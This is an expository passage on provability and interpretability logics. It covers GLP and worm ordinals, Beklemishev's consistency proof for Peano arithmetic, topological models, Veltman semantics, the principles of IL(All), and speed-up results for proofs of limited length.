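GLP has the axioms and rules of GL for each operator [n], together with two schemes that connect the operators. For m < n:

- [m]A → [n]A
- ⟨m⟩A → [n]⟨m⟩A

The axioms of GL hold for [n] because [n] satisfies the three derivability conditions. D3 again follows from a completeness principle, this time for Σn+1 sentences. If ∃xπ(x) is true and π is Πn, then some instance π(k̄) is true, and this instance is one of the extra axioms. T can formalize this argument, and Löb's theorem for [n] follows as before. The scheme [m]A → [n]A holds because every true Πm sentence is equivalent to a true Πn sentence, so the extra axioms for [n] include those for [m], up to equivalence.

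The other scheme, the distinctive one, is ⟨m⟩A → [m+1]⟨m⟩A. It holds because ⟨m⟩A is the negation of a Σm+1 sentence and so is Πm+1, which means that if it is true, it is among the extra axioms available to [m+1]. With A = ⊤ and m = 0, the scheme becomes Con(T) → [1]Con(T). The two operators must differ because if T proved Con(T) → [0]Con(T), then by the formalized second incompleteness theorem T would refute Con(T), which is impossible if T is Σ1-sound.

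One consequence does most of the work in what follows. For m < n, GLP proves

⟨n⟩A ∧ ⟨m⟩B ↔ ⟨n⟩(A ∧ ⟨m⟩B).

For the left-to-right direction, ⟨m⟩B implies [n]⟨m⟩B, so any formula consistent in the sense of ⟨n⟩ remains so when we add ⟨m⟩B. For the right-to-left direction, ⟨n⟩⟨m⟩B implies ⟨m⟩⟨m⟩B, which implies ⟨m⟩B.

In 1986 Giorgi Japaridze proved that GLP is arithmetically complete for the ω-rule reading. In 1993 Konstantin Ignatiev extended the result to many other readings, including the one with true Πn sentences (Fernández-Duque and Joosten, 2018, *Well-orders in the transfinite Japaridze algebra II*). Under these readings, GLP ⊢ A if and only if T, an extension of PA, proves A under every realization. This equivalence holds exactly when T + ⟨n⟩⊤ is consistent for every n (Beklemishev and Gabelaia, 2012, *Topological interpretations of provability logic*). PA meets this condition because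 all its theorems are true.

### Worms and their ranks

A worm is an iterated consistency statement ⟨n₁⟩⟨n₂⟩…⟨nₖ⟩⊤. Worms can be written as just their numbers, so that 101 stands for ⟨1⟩⟨0⟩⟨1⟩⊤ and the empty string for ⊤. Worm A is below worm B if GLP proves that B implies the consistency of A, written GLP ⊢ B → ⟨0⟩A.

The worm 1 is above all the worms 0, 00, 000 and so on. ⟨1⟩⊤ implies ⟨0⟩⊤, so by the equivalence above it implies ⟨1⟩⟨0⟩⊤, and hence ⟨0⟩⟨0⟩⊤. Repeating the argument gives any number of ⟨0⟩s. Such positions have to be measured with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite. After 0, 1, 2, … comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2, …, ω·2, …, ω², …, ω^ω and so on. The limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), … is ε₀. No sequence of ordinals descends forever.

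Any two worms are either comparable or equivalent, and their ranks are exactly the ordinals below ε₀. Joosten (2018), in *Turing-Taylor expansions for arithmetic theories*, gives rules for computing them. The empty worm has rank 0, and:

- The rank of B0A is the rank of A, plus 1, plus the rank of B.
- Adding 1 to every number in a non-empty worm of rank α gives a worm of rank ω^α.

| Worm | Computation | Rank |
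|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 1 + 0 | 1 |
| 00 | 1 + 1 + 0 | 2 |
| 1 | raise 0 | ω |
| 10 | 0 + 1 + ω | ω |
| 01 | ω + 1 + 0 | ω + 1 |
| 101 | ω + 1 + ω | ω·2 |
| 11 | raise 00 | ω² |
| 2 | raise 1 | ω^ω |
| 3 | raise 2 | ω^(ω^ω) |

Ordinal addition depends on the order of the terms, since 1 + ω is ω but ω + 1 is larger. The worms 10 and 1 have the same rank because ⟨1⟩⟨0⟩⊤ and ⟨1⟩⊤ are equivalent.

### A consistency proof for PA

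Lev Beklemishev used worms to measure the strength of PA. He starts from elementary arithmetic, EA, which is another name for IΔ0+EXP. In this subsection, [n] means provability in EA together with true Πn sentences. Adding ⟨2⟩⊤ to EA gives IΣ1, and adding ⟨3⟩⊤ gives IΣ2, which has induction for Σ2 formulas. The pattern continues, so adding all the sentences ⟨n⟩⊤ to EA gives PA.

The main tool is the reduction property, which replaces one strong consistency statement with infinitely many weaker ones. Let Q₀ be ⟨n⟩A and let Qₖ₊₁ be ⟨n⟩(A ∧ Qₖ). Then

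EA + ⟨n+1⟩A proves the same Πn+1 sentences as EA + {Q₀, Q₁, Q₂, …}.

If A is ⊤, the Qₖ are ⟨n⟩⊤, ⟨n⟩⟨n⟩⊤ and so on. GLP proves that ⟨n+1⟩A implies each Qₖ, by the same argument that derived 00 from 1. Proving the converse for Πn+1 sentences requires cut elimination. Pona and Joosten (2019) point out in *The Reduction Property Revisited* that one case is Parsons' classical theorem that IΣ1 proves the same Π2 sentences as primitive recursive arithmetic.

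*Π^0_1-ordinal analysis beyond first-order arithmetic* (Joosten, 2012) presents the consistency proof in EA⁺, which is EA plus an axiom stating that towers of exponentials of any height exist. This is enough to formalize the reduction property. The proof also uses transfinite induction up to ε₀ for Π1 formulas. This principle states that if a property expressed by such a formula holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then it holds of every ordinal below ε₀. The aim is to show ⟨0⟩A for every worm A. The induction hypothesis is that ⟨0⟩B holds for every worm B below A.

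1. If A is ⊤, the claim is the consistency of EA, which EA⁺ proves.
2. If A is ⟨0⟩B, then B is below A, so ⟨0⟩B holds. EA⁺ proves reflection for Σ1 sentences provable in EA, so it proves [0][0]¬B → [0]¬B. Hence ⟨0⟩B implies ⟨0⟩⟨0⟩B, which is ⟨0⟩A.
3. If A is ⟨n+1⟩B, form the sentences Qₖ from B. Each is equivalent to a worm below A, so ⟨0⟩Qₖ holds for every k. If EA + A were inconsistent, it would prove 0 = 1. By the reduction property, EA would then refute some Qₖ, which is impossible.

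So ⟨0⟩⟨n⟩⊤ holds for every n. A proof of a contradiction in PA would use only finitely many of the axioms ⟨n⟩⊤, and the strongest of them implies the rest, so PA is consistent.

Since PA contains EA⁺ but does not prove Con(PA), it cannot prove this form of induction up to ε₀. Gerhard Gentzen had proved the consistency of PA by induction up to ε₀ in 1936. Both proofs replace induction for formulas of unlimited complexity with induction for simple formulas along a longer ordering, so they reassure only someone who finds the longer ordering more evident. Joosten also concedes that artificial notations for ordinals can make PA appear much weaker or stronger, so the result depends on judging which notation is natural.

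Beklemishev's method assigns each theory the number of times one must add a consistency statement, starting from EA, to prove all the theory's Π1 theorems. PA gets ε₀ and PA + Con(PA) gets ε₀·2, whereas earlier, less sensitive methods assign ε₀ to both.

### Every worm dies

Worms also yield a statement about strings of numbers that PA cannot prove. Start with any worm and change it in steps numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At step k:

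- If the worm begins with 0, remove that 0.
- If it begins with a larger number n, take the longest initial part that contains no number below n. Reduce the first number of this part by 1, and put k + 1 copies of the result in its place.

The worm dies when nothing is left. The worm 1 becomes 00, then 0, and dies at step 3. The worm 2 lasts longer:

| After step | Worm | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | ω^ω |
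| 1 | 11 | ω² |
| 2 | 010101 | ω·3 + 1 |
| 3 | 10101 | ω·3 |
| 4 | 000000101 | ω·2 + 6 |
| 10 | 101 | ω·2 |
| 11 | thirteen 0s, then 1 | ω + 13 |
| 24 | 1 | ω |
| 25 | twenty-six 0s | 26 |
| 51 | empty | 0 |

The worm 3 becomes 22, then 121212, and after step 3 it is 24 numbers long. It still eventually becomes empty, as every worm does, because each step lowers its ordinal rank and a sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever.

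PA proves that any particular worm dies, since a finite calculation confirms it, but PA does not prove that every worm dies. *Arithmetical and Hyperarithmetical Worm Battles* (Fernández-Duque, Joosten and colleagues, 2021) shows that EA proves the statement "every worm with no number above n dies" equivalent to the Σ1-soundness of IΣn. IΣn therefore cannot prove this statement. PA can prove it for each n separately, because PA proves the Σ1-soundness of each IΣn, but it cannot prove the generalisation to all n.

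### Why GLP has no adequate Kripke frames

A Kripke frame for GLP would need an accessibility relation Rₙ for every operator. Fernández-Duque (2018), in *The polytopologies of transfinite provability logic*, gives a short proof that the axioms force all but one of these relations to be empty. Suppose that all the axioms are valid on a frame and that w R₁ v.

1. Since [0]A → [1]A is valid, w R₀ v.
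2. Since ⟨0⟩A → [1]⟨0⟩A is valid, every world u with w R₀ u also satisfies v R₀ u.
3. Taking v for u gives v R₀ v, which Löb's axiom for [0] excludes.

R₁ is therefore empty, and by the same argument so are R₂, R₃ and the rest. So [1]⊥ is valid on every frame for GLP. But GLP does not prove [1]⊥, since that formula would mean that T is not Σ1-sound.

One way round this is to weaken the logic. In *On provability logics with linearly ordered modalities*, Beklemishev, Fernández-Duque and Joosten (2018) use a logic J, in which [m]A → [m][n]A replaces [m]A → [n]A. J is complete for a class of finite frames. GLP proves A exactly when J proves that A follows from finitely many instances of the replaced axiom, much as GLS reduces to GL. GLP is therefore decidable. It also has unique fixed points and Craig interpolation. GL and GLP are both PSPACE-complete, but only GLP remains so when restricted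 to formulas without letters.

Ignatiev found a single Kripke model in which a formula without letters is true at every world exactly when it is a theorem of GLP. The worlds are sequences of ordinals (α₀, α₁, α₂, …) below ε₀. If an entry is written as a sum of non-increasing powers of ω, the next entry is at most the last exponent in that sum. An entry of 0 can be followed only by 0. A step along Rₙ keeps the entries before αₙ and lowers αₙ.

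The frame of this model does not validate GLP. For example, (ω, 0, 0, …) is accessible from (ω, 1, 0, …) by R₁ but not by R₀, so [0]p → [1]p fails at (ω, 1, 0, …) when p is false only at (ω, 0, 0, …). A formula without letters cannot be false only at (ω, 0, 0, …). If it is false there, it is also false at (k, 0, 0, …) for every large enough number k, and all these worlds are accessible from (ω, 1, 0, …) by R₀.

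### Limit points in place of accessible worlds

The full logic has topological models. A topological space is a set of points with a family of subsets, called open sets, that includes the empty set and the whole space and is closed under unions and finite intersections. A point x is a limit point of a set A if every open set containing x also contains a point of A other than x. In a topological model, each formula stands for a set of points, and ◇A stands for the set of limit points of A.

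Harold Simmons and Leo Esakia discovered independently in the 1970s that Löb's axiom holds exactly when the space is scattered. A space is scattered if every non-empty set A of its points has an isolated point, meaning a point of A that is not a limit point of A. Written with ◇, the axiom is ◇A → ◇(A ∧ ¬◇A), which means that every limit point of A is a limit point of A's isolated points. Suppose that the space is scattered, x is a limit point of A, and U is an open set containing x. The part of A inside U is non-empty, so it has an isolated point y. This y is also isolated in A, because U is open, and it differs from x, because x is a limit point of A. Conversely, suppose that the axiom holds and A is non-empty. If A has no limit points, all its points are isolated. If A has a limit point, that point is also a limit point of A's isolated points, so A has at least one isolated point.

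Kripke frames for GL are a special case, in which a set is open if it contains every world accessible from its members. The ordinals are another example. In the order topology, an ordinal is a limit point of A if members of A below it come arbitrarily close to it. The ordinal ω is a limit point of the finite numbers, so ◇⊤ is true at ω. The formula ◇◇⊤ is first true at ω², the limit of ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on. Merab Abashidze and Andreas Blass proved that on any ordinal greater than or equal to ω^ω, the formulas valid in this topology are exactly the theorems of GL.

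A topological model of GLP has a sequence of scattered topologies on the same points. Each topology must include the open sets of the one before it, which makes [n]A → [n+1]A valid. The limit points of any set of points under one topology must also form an open set in the next, which makes ⟨n⟩A → [n+1]⟨n⟩A valid. Given a first topology, one can try to build the others by adding only the open sets that these conditions require.

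This fails on a countable ordinal. Every limit ordinal in it is the only limit point of some increasing sequence, so it forms an open set by itself in the next topology. That topology therefore has no limit points, and [1]⊥ is valid. On larger ordinals, the next topology can have limit points, because no countable sequence of smaller ordinals approaches the first uncountable ordinal. The order topology is followed by the club topology, whose limit points are the limit ordinals that no such sequence approaches. The Mahlo topology comes after that.

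From here on, the answers depend on set theory. Beklemishev and Gabelaia report that the Mahlo topology has a limit point only if a certain kind of large cardinal exists. The usual axioms, ZFC, cannot prove that one exists if they are consistent, so they cannot prove that GLP is complete for this sequence. Even for the club topology alone, Blass showed that GL is complete if all sets are constructible in Gödel's sense but, if the existence of Mahlo cardinals is consistent with ZFC, incomplete in some other models of set theory.

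In *Completeness of the Gödel–Löb Provability Logic for Finite Derived Ordinal Topologies*, Golshani (2026) uses a much stronger large-cardinal assumption to construct a model of set theory in which GL is complete for every topology in the sequence. In the same model, GLP with two operators is complete for the order and club topologies, for the Mahlo topology and its successor, and for each later pair. This does not settle whether full GLP can be complete for the whole sequence, a question that *Periodic frames* (2024) lists as open.

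Less natural spaces avoid these problems. *Topological completeness of the provability logic GLP* (2011) proves that GLP is complete for the class of all suitable spaces, and even for a single one whose points are the ordinals below ε₀. The proof enlarges each topology as far as possible before adding the sets of limit points. This makes the later topologies smaller, because a larger topology has fewer sets of limit points to add. The construction uses Zorn's lemma, so it does not describe the topologies explicitly.

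### The reflection calculus

Beklemishev's analysis of PA uses only a small part of GLP. The reflection calculus, RC, isolates a similar part, in which formulas contain only ⊤, letters, ∧ and the operators ⟨n⟩. Like QRC₁, it derives statements A ⊢ B. It has the same rules for ∧, the same rules for each ⟨n⟩ as QRC₁ has for ◇, and two axioms that connect the operators, for m < n:

- ⟨n⟩A ⊢ ⟨m⟩A
- ⟨n⟩A ∧ ⟨m⟩B ⊢ ⟨n⟩(A ∧ ⟨m⟩B)

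RC derives A ⊢ B exactly when GLP proves A → B, and a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether it does, as de Almeida Borges and Joosten (2018) explain in *The Worm Calculus*. RC also has adequate Kripke frames. The argument against frames for GLP does not apply to RC, because it needs Löb's axiom to rule out a world accessible from itself, and RC cannot express that axiom.

Every formula of RC without letters is equivalent to a worm. For example, ⟨1⟩⊤ ∧ ⟨0⟩⟨1⟩⊤ is equivalent to 101. De Almeida Borges and Joosten therefore also drop ∧ and give a calculus whose only formulas are worms. According to Saitou and Noguchi, they have also formalized it in Rocq. *Modular proof analysis and cut elimination for the Reflection Calculi* (2026) treats RC with a single operator and its quantified version, QRC₁.

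### Transfinitely many operators

GLP can be extended beyond the finite numbers by adding operators [ω], [ω+1] and so on, with the same two schemes for any pair of operators. Beklemishev and colleagues show that this makes deciding theorems no harder in principle, even if the operators form an arbitrary linear order. A formula contains only finitely many operators, and it is a theorem exactly when renumbering them 0, 1, 2, … in the same order gives a theorem of GLP.

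The arithmetical reading is harder to extend. The natural next step after all the [n] is provability from all true arithmetical sentences, but by Tarski's theorem no arithmetical formula defines the set of these sentences. Beklemishev and Pakhomov therefore add truth predicates to the language. Fernández-Duque and colleagues prove that the axioms hold for the resulting operators and extend the worm game to them. If a worm begins with a limit ordinal such as ω, step k replaces that ordinal with the k-th member of a fixed sequence approaching it. The statement that every worm with all entries below ω·2 dies is equivalent to the Σ1-soundness of ACA. This theory extends PA with sets of numbers defined by arithmetical formulas and with induction for every formula of the larger language, and it proves the consistency of PA.

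## Logics of interpretability between theories

All the operators of GLP express some kind of provability. Interpretability logic instead adds to GL an operator that compares theories by whether one can define a model of the other.

An interpretation of a theory V in a theory U is a translation of V's language into U's under which every theorem of V becomes a theorem of U. It uses a formula δ(x) to pick out the objects of U that serve as V's objects, and translates each symbol of V by a formula of U. The translation keeps the connectives unchanged and restricts the quantifiers to objects satisfying δ, so ∀xA becomes ∀x(δ(x) → A′), where A′ is the translation of A.

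Joosten and Visser (2000), in *The Interpretability Logic Of All Reasonable Arithmetical Theories*, give the example of interpreting the theory of the elliptic plane in three-dimensional Euclidean geometry. The translation replaces "point" with "line through O" and "line" with "plane through O", where O is a fixed point. The axiom that two distinct lines meet in exactly one point becomes the statement that two distinct planes through O share exactly one line through O, which is a Euclidean theorem. A contradiction in elliptic geometry would therefore translate into a contradiction in Euclidean geometry. The translation also defines a model of elliptic geometry inside every model of Euclidean geometry.

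In this section T need not extend PA. It can also be a weaker theory of arithmetic, or a set theory with a fixed definition of the natural numbers. One such set theory is Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB), which has classes as well as sets and, unlike PA, can be axiomatized with finitely many axioms. GL is the provability logic of both PA and GB if both are Σ1-sound; their logics of interpretability are different.

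### The basic logic IL

The formula A ▷ B means that T + A interprets T + B. Albert Visser introduced the main logics with this operator around 1987. The weakest of them, IL, adds five axioms to GL:

| Axiom | Reason |
|---|---|
| J1: □(A → B) → A ▷ B | T + A already proves everything that T + B proves, so no translation is needed |
| J2: (A ▷ B) ∧ (B ▷ C) → A ▷ C | Apply one translation after the other |
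| J3: (A ▷ C) ∧ (B ▷ C) → (A ∨ B) ▷ C | Use the first translation if A holds and the second if it does not |
| J4: A ▷ B → (◇A → ◇B) | A contradiction in T + B would translate into one in T + A |
| J5: ◇A ▷ A | Gödel's completeness theorem, formalized in T |

J5 holds because T + ◇A can define a model of T + A. The definition follows the usual proof of the completeness theorem, which goes through all sentences in order and adds each one that is consistent with the theory built so far. The result is a complete theory, from which one can construct a model. An arithmetical formula can define this construction if T + A is consistent, and T + ◇A includes the assumption that it is.

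The operator ▷ makes □ redundant, because IL proves that □A is equivalent to ¬A ▷ ⊥. The theory T + ¬A interprets an inconsistent theory only if it is itself inconsistent, that is, only if T proves A.

### PA interprets PA + ¬Con(PA)

J5 and Löb's axiom together give a stronger form of the second incompleteness theorem:

1. IL ⊢ ◇A → ◇(A ∧ □¬A), which is Löb's axiom for ¬A, contraposed.
2. IL ⊢ ◇A ▷ ◇(A ∧ □¬A), from line 1 by necessitation and J1.
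3. IL ⊢ ◇(A ∧ □¬A) ▷ (A ∧ □¬A), by J5.
4. IL ⊢ ◇A ▷ (A ∧ □¬A), from lines 2 and 3 by J2.
5. IL ⊢ (A ∧ □¬A) ▷ (A ∧ □¬A), by J1.
6. IL ⊢ ((A ∧ □¬A) ∨ ◇A) ▷ (A ∧ □¬A), from lines 4 and 5 by J3.
7. IL ⊢ A ▷ (A ∧ □¬A), since A implies the disjunction in line 6.

If A is ⊤, line 7 becomes ⊤ ▷ □⊥, so T interprets T + ¬Con(T). Solomon Feferman proved this for PA in 1960. By J4, ⊤ ▷ □⊥ implies ◇⊤ → ◇□⊥, which is the formalized second incompleteness theorem. That theorem shows only that PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent if PA is. Feferman's result also shows how to define a model of PA + ¬Con(PA) inside any model of PA.

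The derivation shows how to interpret PA + ¬Con(PA) in PA. If ¬Con(PA) holds, the interpretation leaves the numbers as they are. If Con(PA) holds, then PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent by the formalized second incompleteness theorem, and the interpretation uses the model that the completeness theorem supplies. Con(PA) is true in the standard model, so the interpretation's formulas define a non-standard model there.

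### Veltman models

Frank Veltman found suitable models soon after Visser introduced the logics. A Veltman frame is a frame for GL in which every world x also has a relation Sₓ between the worlds accessible from x. Each Sₓ is reflexive and transitive, and if y and z are accessible from x and y R z, then y Sₓ z. The clause for the new operator is

A ▷ B is true at x if and only if, for every y accessible from x, if A is true at y, then B is true at some z with y Sₓ z.

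One can think of a step along Sₓ as a move from a model to another model defined inside it. Staying in the same model counts as such a move (J1), and so do two moves in succession (J2). J5 holds because R-steps also count as Sₓ-steps. Dick de Jongh and Veltman proved that the theorems of IL are exactly the formulas true at every world of every Veltman model.

### Montagna's principle

According to Montagna's principle, M, one can add the same provability statement to both sides:

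A ▷ B → (A ∧ □C) ▷ (B ∧ □C).

*Two series of formalized interpretability principles for weak systems of arithmetic* (Goris and Joosten, 2015) explains why this holds if T proves full induction (induction for every formula of its language). If T + A defines a model of T + B, we can map 0 to the model's zero and, whenever x has a value, map x + 1 to that value's successor in the model. By induction, every number has a value, and the values form an initial segment of the model's numbers. The map also preserves addition and multiplication. So if x codes a proof of C, its value satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of C" in the model, and □C holds there too.

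M limits what PA can interpret. Put ◇B for B and ¬B for C. The right-hand side becomes ◇B ∧ □¬B, a contradiction, so T + A ∧ □¬B must be inconsistent. Hence M implies

A ▷ ◇B → □(A → ◇B).

If T has full induction, T + A therefore interprets T + ◇B only if it already proves ◇B.

GB proves induction for formulas that quantify only over sets, but not for all formulas that quantify over classes, so the map from numbers to the model's numbers may not be defined everywhere. Pavel Pudlák proved that it is always defined on some cut, a definable initial segment of the numbers that contains 0 and is closed under successor and the other basic operations. A theory without full induction may be unable to prove that a cut contains every number. If the code of a proof of C lies outside the cut, then □C can be true in T + A and false in the model.

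In Joosten and Visser's example, whether GB proves or refutes Con(ZF) depends on how "number" is defined. GB neither proves nor refutes Con(ZF) for its usual numbers, proves it when the quantifier ranges only over a certain cut, and refutes it under a third definition.

The logic ILM is IL plus M. Alessandro Berarducci and Volodya Shavrukov independently proved that it is the interpretability logic of every Σ1-sound theory T with full induction, such as PA. This means that ILM ⊢ A exactly when T proves every realization of A. Both proofs adapt Solovay's method to Veltman models. *Provability Models* (2025) notes that finite Veltman models suffice for the completeness of ILM, so ILM is decidable.

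### The persistence principle

The other characteristic principle, P, is

A ▷ B → □(A ▷ B).

The persistence principle, A ▷ B → □(A ▷ B), holds when T has finitely many axioms. A translation is then an interpretation of T + B in T + A exactly when a single sentence, the translated conjunction of all the axioms of T + B, has a proof in T + A. The statement that some translation has such a proof is a Σ1 sentence, so T proves that this sentence implies its own provability in T.

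If T is PA, there are infinitely many translated axioms, and A ▷ B states that each of them has a proof. The sentence is no longer Σ1, and PA may be unable to prove it even when it is true.

Adding P to IL gives ILP. Visser proved that ILP is the interpretability logic of every Σ1-sound theory with finitely many axioms that proves the existence of towers of exponentials of any height. GB is one of these theories.

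Veltman frames make it easy to check that neither principle implies the other. M is valid on the frames where y Sₓ z and z R u imply y R u. P is valid on those where x R y, y R z and z Sₓ u imply z S_y u. Each of the following models has four worlds, x, y, z and u:

| | M fails at x, P is valid | P fails at x, M is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible from x | y, z, u | y, z, u |
| Other steps along R | z to u | y to z |
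| Additional step along Sₓ | y to z | z to u |
| A is true only at | y | z |
| B is true only at | z | u |
| C is false only at | u | any choice |

In the model where M fails, the step from y to z makes A ▷ B true at x. Nothing is accessible from y, so □C is true at y. But □C is false at z, the only world where B is true, so (A ∧ □C) ▷ (B ∧ □C) is false at x. In the model where P fails, the step from z to u makes A ▷ B true at x. But A ▷ B is false at y, because A is true at z and u is not accessible from y.

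By the completeness theorems, each model has a counterpart in arithmetic. Perini Brogi, Negri and Olivetti (2025), in *Modular Sequent Calculi for Interpretability Logics*, point out that principle M therefore holds for PA but not for GB, while principle P holds for GB but not for PA.

### Principles for all reasonable theories

The logic depends on the theory, so logicians also look for principles that hold for every theory. They write IL(All) for the set of formulas that every reasonable theory proves under every realization. Goris and Joosten call a theory reasonable if it extends a certain weak arithmetic and an algorithm can recognise its axioms in polynomial time. Joosten and Visser also require that the theory can code finite sequences of its objects, but they deliberately leave the term somewhat open. If only the theories that prove exponentiation total turn out to share a nice logic,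 they propose to call those theories reasonable.

IL(All) contains IL and is contained in both ILM and ILP. It is larger than IL, which is not the interpretability logic of any theory. Logicians study IL all the same, partly because, as *Uniform interpolation for interpretability logic* (2025) notes, it contains a good portion of the other interpretability logics. The best-known additional principles are:

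| Name | Principle |
|---|---|
| W | A ▷ B → A ▷ (B ∧ □¬A) |
| M₀ | A ▷ B → (◇A ∧ □C) ▷ (B ∧ □C) |
| P₀ | A ▷ ◇B → □(A ▷ B) |
| R | A ▷ B → ¬(A ▷ ¬C) ▷ (B ∧ □C) |

Both ILM and ILP prove W, for different reasons. Assume A ▷ B.

- In ILM, A ▷ (A ∧ □¬A) is a theorem, and M turns A ▷ B into (A ∧ □¬A) ▷ (B ∧ □¬A). J2 joins the two.
- In ILP, P gives □(A ▷ B), so J4 gives □(◇A → ◇B), which is the same as □(□¬B → □¬A). Since B ▷ (B ∧ □¬B) is a theorem, it follows that B ▷ (B ∧ □¬A), and J2 gives the result.

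W also implies that a consistent theory T cannot interpret T + Con(T), although it does interpret T + ¬Con(T). If B is ◇A, the right-hand side of W contains the contradiction ◇A ∧ □¬A, so W implies A ▷ ◇A → □¬A. With A = ⊤, this means that if T interprets T + Con(T), then T is inconsistent.

Two such proofs do not show that a principle belongs to IL(All), because some theories have neither full induction nor finitely many axioms. Primitive recursive arithmetic is one such theory, and its interpretability logic is unknown. According to *Feferman Interpretability* (Joosten, Mikec and Visser, 2024), logicians know a class of Kripke models that characterises the interpretability logic of elementary arithmetic (EA), but no axioms for it.

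In 2000 Joosten and Visser conjectured that IL with W, M₀ and P₀ is all of IL(All). Joosten and Goris refuted the conjecture in *The many faces of interpretability* by studying frames. P₀ is valid on the frames where x R y, y R z, z Sₓ u and u R v imply z S_y v. The principle R is also valid on all these frames, but the conjectured axioms do not prove it. Veltman frames cannot separate P₀ from the principle R, but finer frames due to Rineke Verbrugge can, because their Sₓ relates worlds to sets of worlds.

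R strengthens M₀, since ◇A ∧ □C implies ¬(A ▷ ¬C) by J4. Goris and Joosten present an arithmetical proof of R in which a search for small proofs makes up for missing induction. Suppose T + A interprets T + B, and let J be the cut that Pudlák's theorem provides, so that proofs with codes in J have counterparts in the model of T + B.

1. Suppose that T + A does not interpret T + ¬C. Then T + A does not prove that J contains no proof of C. If it did, T + ¬C would be consistent as far as J is concerned, and a version of the completeness theorem for cuts would define a model of T + ¬C in T + A.
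2. So "A holds, and C has a proof in J" is consistent with T.
3. T can prove that step 2 follows from ¬(A ▷ ¬C). By J5, T + ¬(A ▷ ¬C) therefore interprets T + "A holds, and C has a proof in J".
4. By the choice of J, that theory interprets T + B ∧ □C.

Goris and Joosten later found two infinite series of principles in IL(All), again using cuts in their proofs. One series begins with R, and its members grow in strength.

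Joosten and colleagues prove both series again by making any theory behave as if it had finitely many axioms. Let k be an interpretation of T + B in T + A. They replace T with a theory Tᵏ whose axioms are the sentences φ ∧ (p̄ = p̄), where φ is an axiom of T and p codes a proof in T + A of the translation of φ under k. Since k is an interpretation, T + A proves the translation of every axiom of T, so T and Tᵏ have the same theorems.

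As with Feferman's formula for the axioms of PA, T may be unable to prove that T and Tᵏ agree. But T does prove that k interprets Tᵏ + B in T + A, because each axiom of Tᵏ comes with a proof in T + A of its translation under k. This gives a version of P for every reasonable theory, with Tᵏ in place of T on the right of ▷. Proofs in ILP can then often be adapted, provided that one keeps track of where Tᵏ has replaced T. The method also covers theories that cannot code sequences of all their objects, whereas the proofs with cuts require such coding.

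Nobody knows whether the principles found so far are all of IL(All), and Frigola González, Joosten and colleagues (2026), in *Ultrafilter Extensions for Veltman Semantics*, still list its characterisation as a long-standing open problem. They study a condition on frames that might be relevant:

if x R y, y Sₓ z, z R u, y R v and v Sₓ u, then y R u.

Every ILM frame satisfies this condition because y Sₓ z and z R u already imply y R u. Every ILP frame also satisfies it because x R y, y R v and v Sₓ u imply v S_y u, and S_y relates only worlds accessible from y.

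Frigola González and colleagues prove that no modal formula defines this condition. They construct one frame that satisfies the condition and one that violates it, and show that every formula valid on the first is also valid on the second. Some undiscovered principle may still be valid on all frames that satisfy the condition.

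## Löb's theorem and incompleteness for proofs of limited length

Prov(A) means that A has a T-proof of any length. If we instead ask for a proof up to a given length, there are only finitely many candidates to check, so T can prove or refute the statement that A has such a proof, and several of the results above change. Unless stated otherwise, the length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

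Let f be a fast-growing computable function. For each n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence Gₙ with

T ⊢ Gₙ ↔ "Gₙ has no T-proof of length at most f(n)".

If Gₙ had a proof in T of length at most f(n), T could verify that proof and thereby refute Gₙ, which is impossible if T is consistent. So Gₙ has no proof that short, which makes it true. Unlike the ordinary Gödel sentence, Gₙ is also provable in T, because there are only finitely many strings of length at most f(n) and T can verify that none of them is a proof of Gₙ. Every proof of Gₙ is longer than f(n), but Gₙ itself is short, because it contains a definition of f and the number n, which takes about log n symbols in binary.

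Saitou and Noguchi machine-checked a version that limits the proof's code number instead of its length. Their function supexp(x) starts with x and replaces the current value v with 2^v a total of x times, so supexp(2) is 16 and supexp(3) is 2^256. For every number e, a Σ1-sound T proves the corresponding sentence, but only by proofs with codes of at least supexp(e). In their coding, a proof with n characters has a code of roughly 2^n, so the proof must have at least about 256 characters for e = 3 and about 2^65,536 for e = 4.

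T's shortest proof that Gₙ is provable is much shorter than its shortest proof of Gₙ. T can argue by cases. If Gₙ has a proof of length at most f(n), it is provable. If it has none, checking all the candidates proves Gₙ, so it is also provable. If T can prove that f has a value for every n, it can make this argument once for all n, and then needs only about log n symbols to apply it to a particular one. Rohit Parikh pointed out this kind of gap in 1971. T also has no short proof of the reflection principle for Gₙ, Prov(Gₙ) → Gₙ. T proves this implication because Gₙ is a theorem, but a short proof of it, combined with the short proof of Prov(Gₙ), would give a short proof of Gₙ.

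### Speed-up

T + Con(T) has short proofs of all the sentences Gₙ. The argument that Gₙ is true if T is consistent works inside T, so T ⊢ Con(T) → ∀nGₙ, and substituting the numeral for n then gives Gₙ. Adding the single axiom Con(T) shortens these proofs from more than f(n) symbols to about log n.

In a short note in 1936, Gödel announced that some proofs become shorter with each step from one order of arithmetic to the next, and that no computable function bounds how much shorter they become. Second-order arithmetic adds quantifiers over sets of numbers to first-order arithmetic, third-order arithmetic adds quantifiers over sets of such sets, and so on. Gödel measured length in lines rather than symbols, and he gave no proof. The first publicly known proof is by Buss (2014), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, the online edition of a paper from 1994.

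In 1971, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski found a very short argument for proofs whose length is measured in symbols. It applies to any new axiom σ that T does not already prove. Suppose that a computable function f bounds the speed-up, so that every theorem of T with a proof of length m in T + σ has a proof of length at most f(m) in T.

1. Take any sentence φ. T + σ proves σ ∨ φ in a few steps, because σ is an axiom.
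2. If T proves σ ∨ φ at all, it therefore has a proof whose length we can bound in advance.
3. T proves σ ∨ φ exactly when T + ¬σ proves φ. So a program could decide whether T + ¬σ proves φ by checking all T-proofs up to the bound.
4. But T + ¬σ is a consistent extension of PA, and no algorithm decides the theorems of such a theory.

Saitou and Noguchi have machine-checked this theorem too. Pudlák (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, finds the theorem rather disturbing for anyone who hopes to explain why a problem like P versus NP is hard to solve. Even if someone showed that P ≠ NP has no proof of feasible length in the set theory ZF, it might still have a short proof in ZF + Con(ZF).

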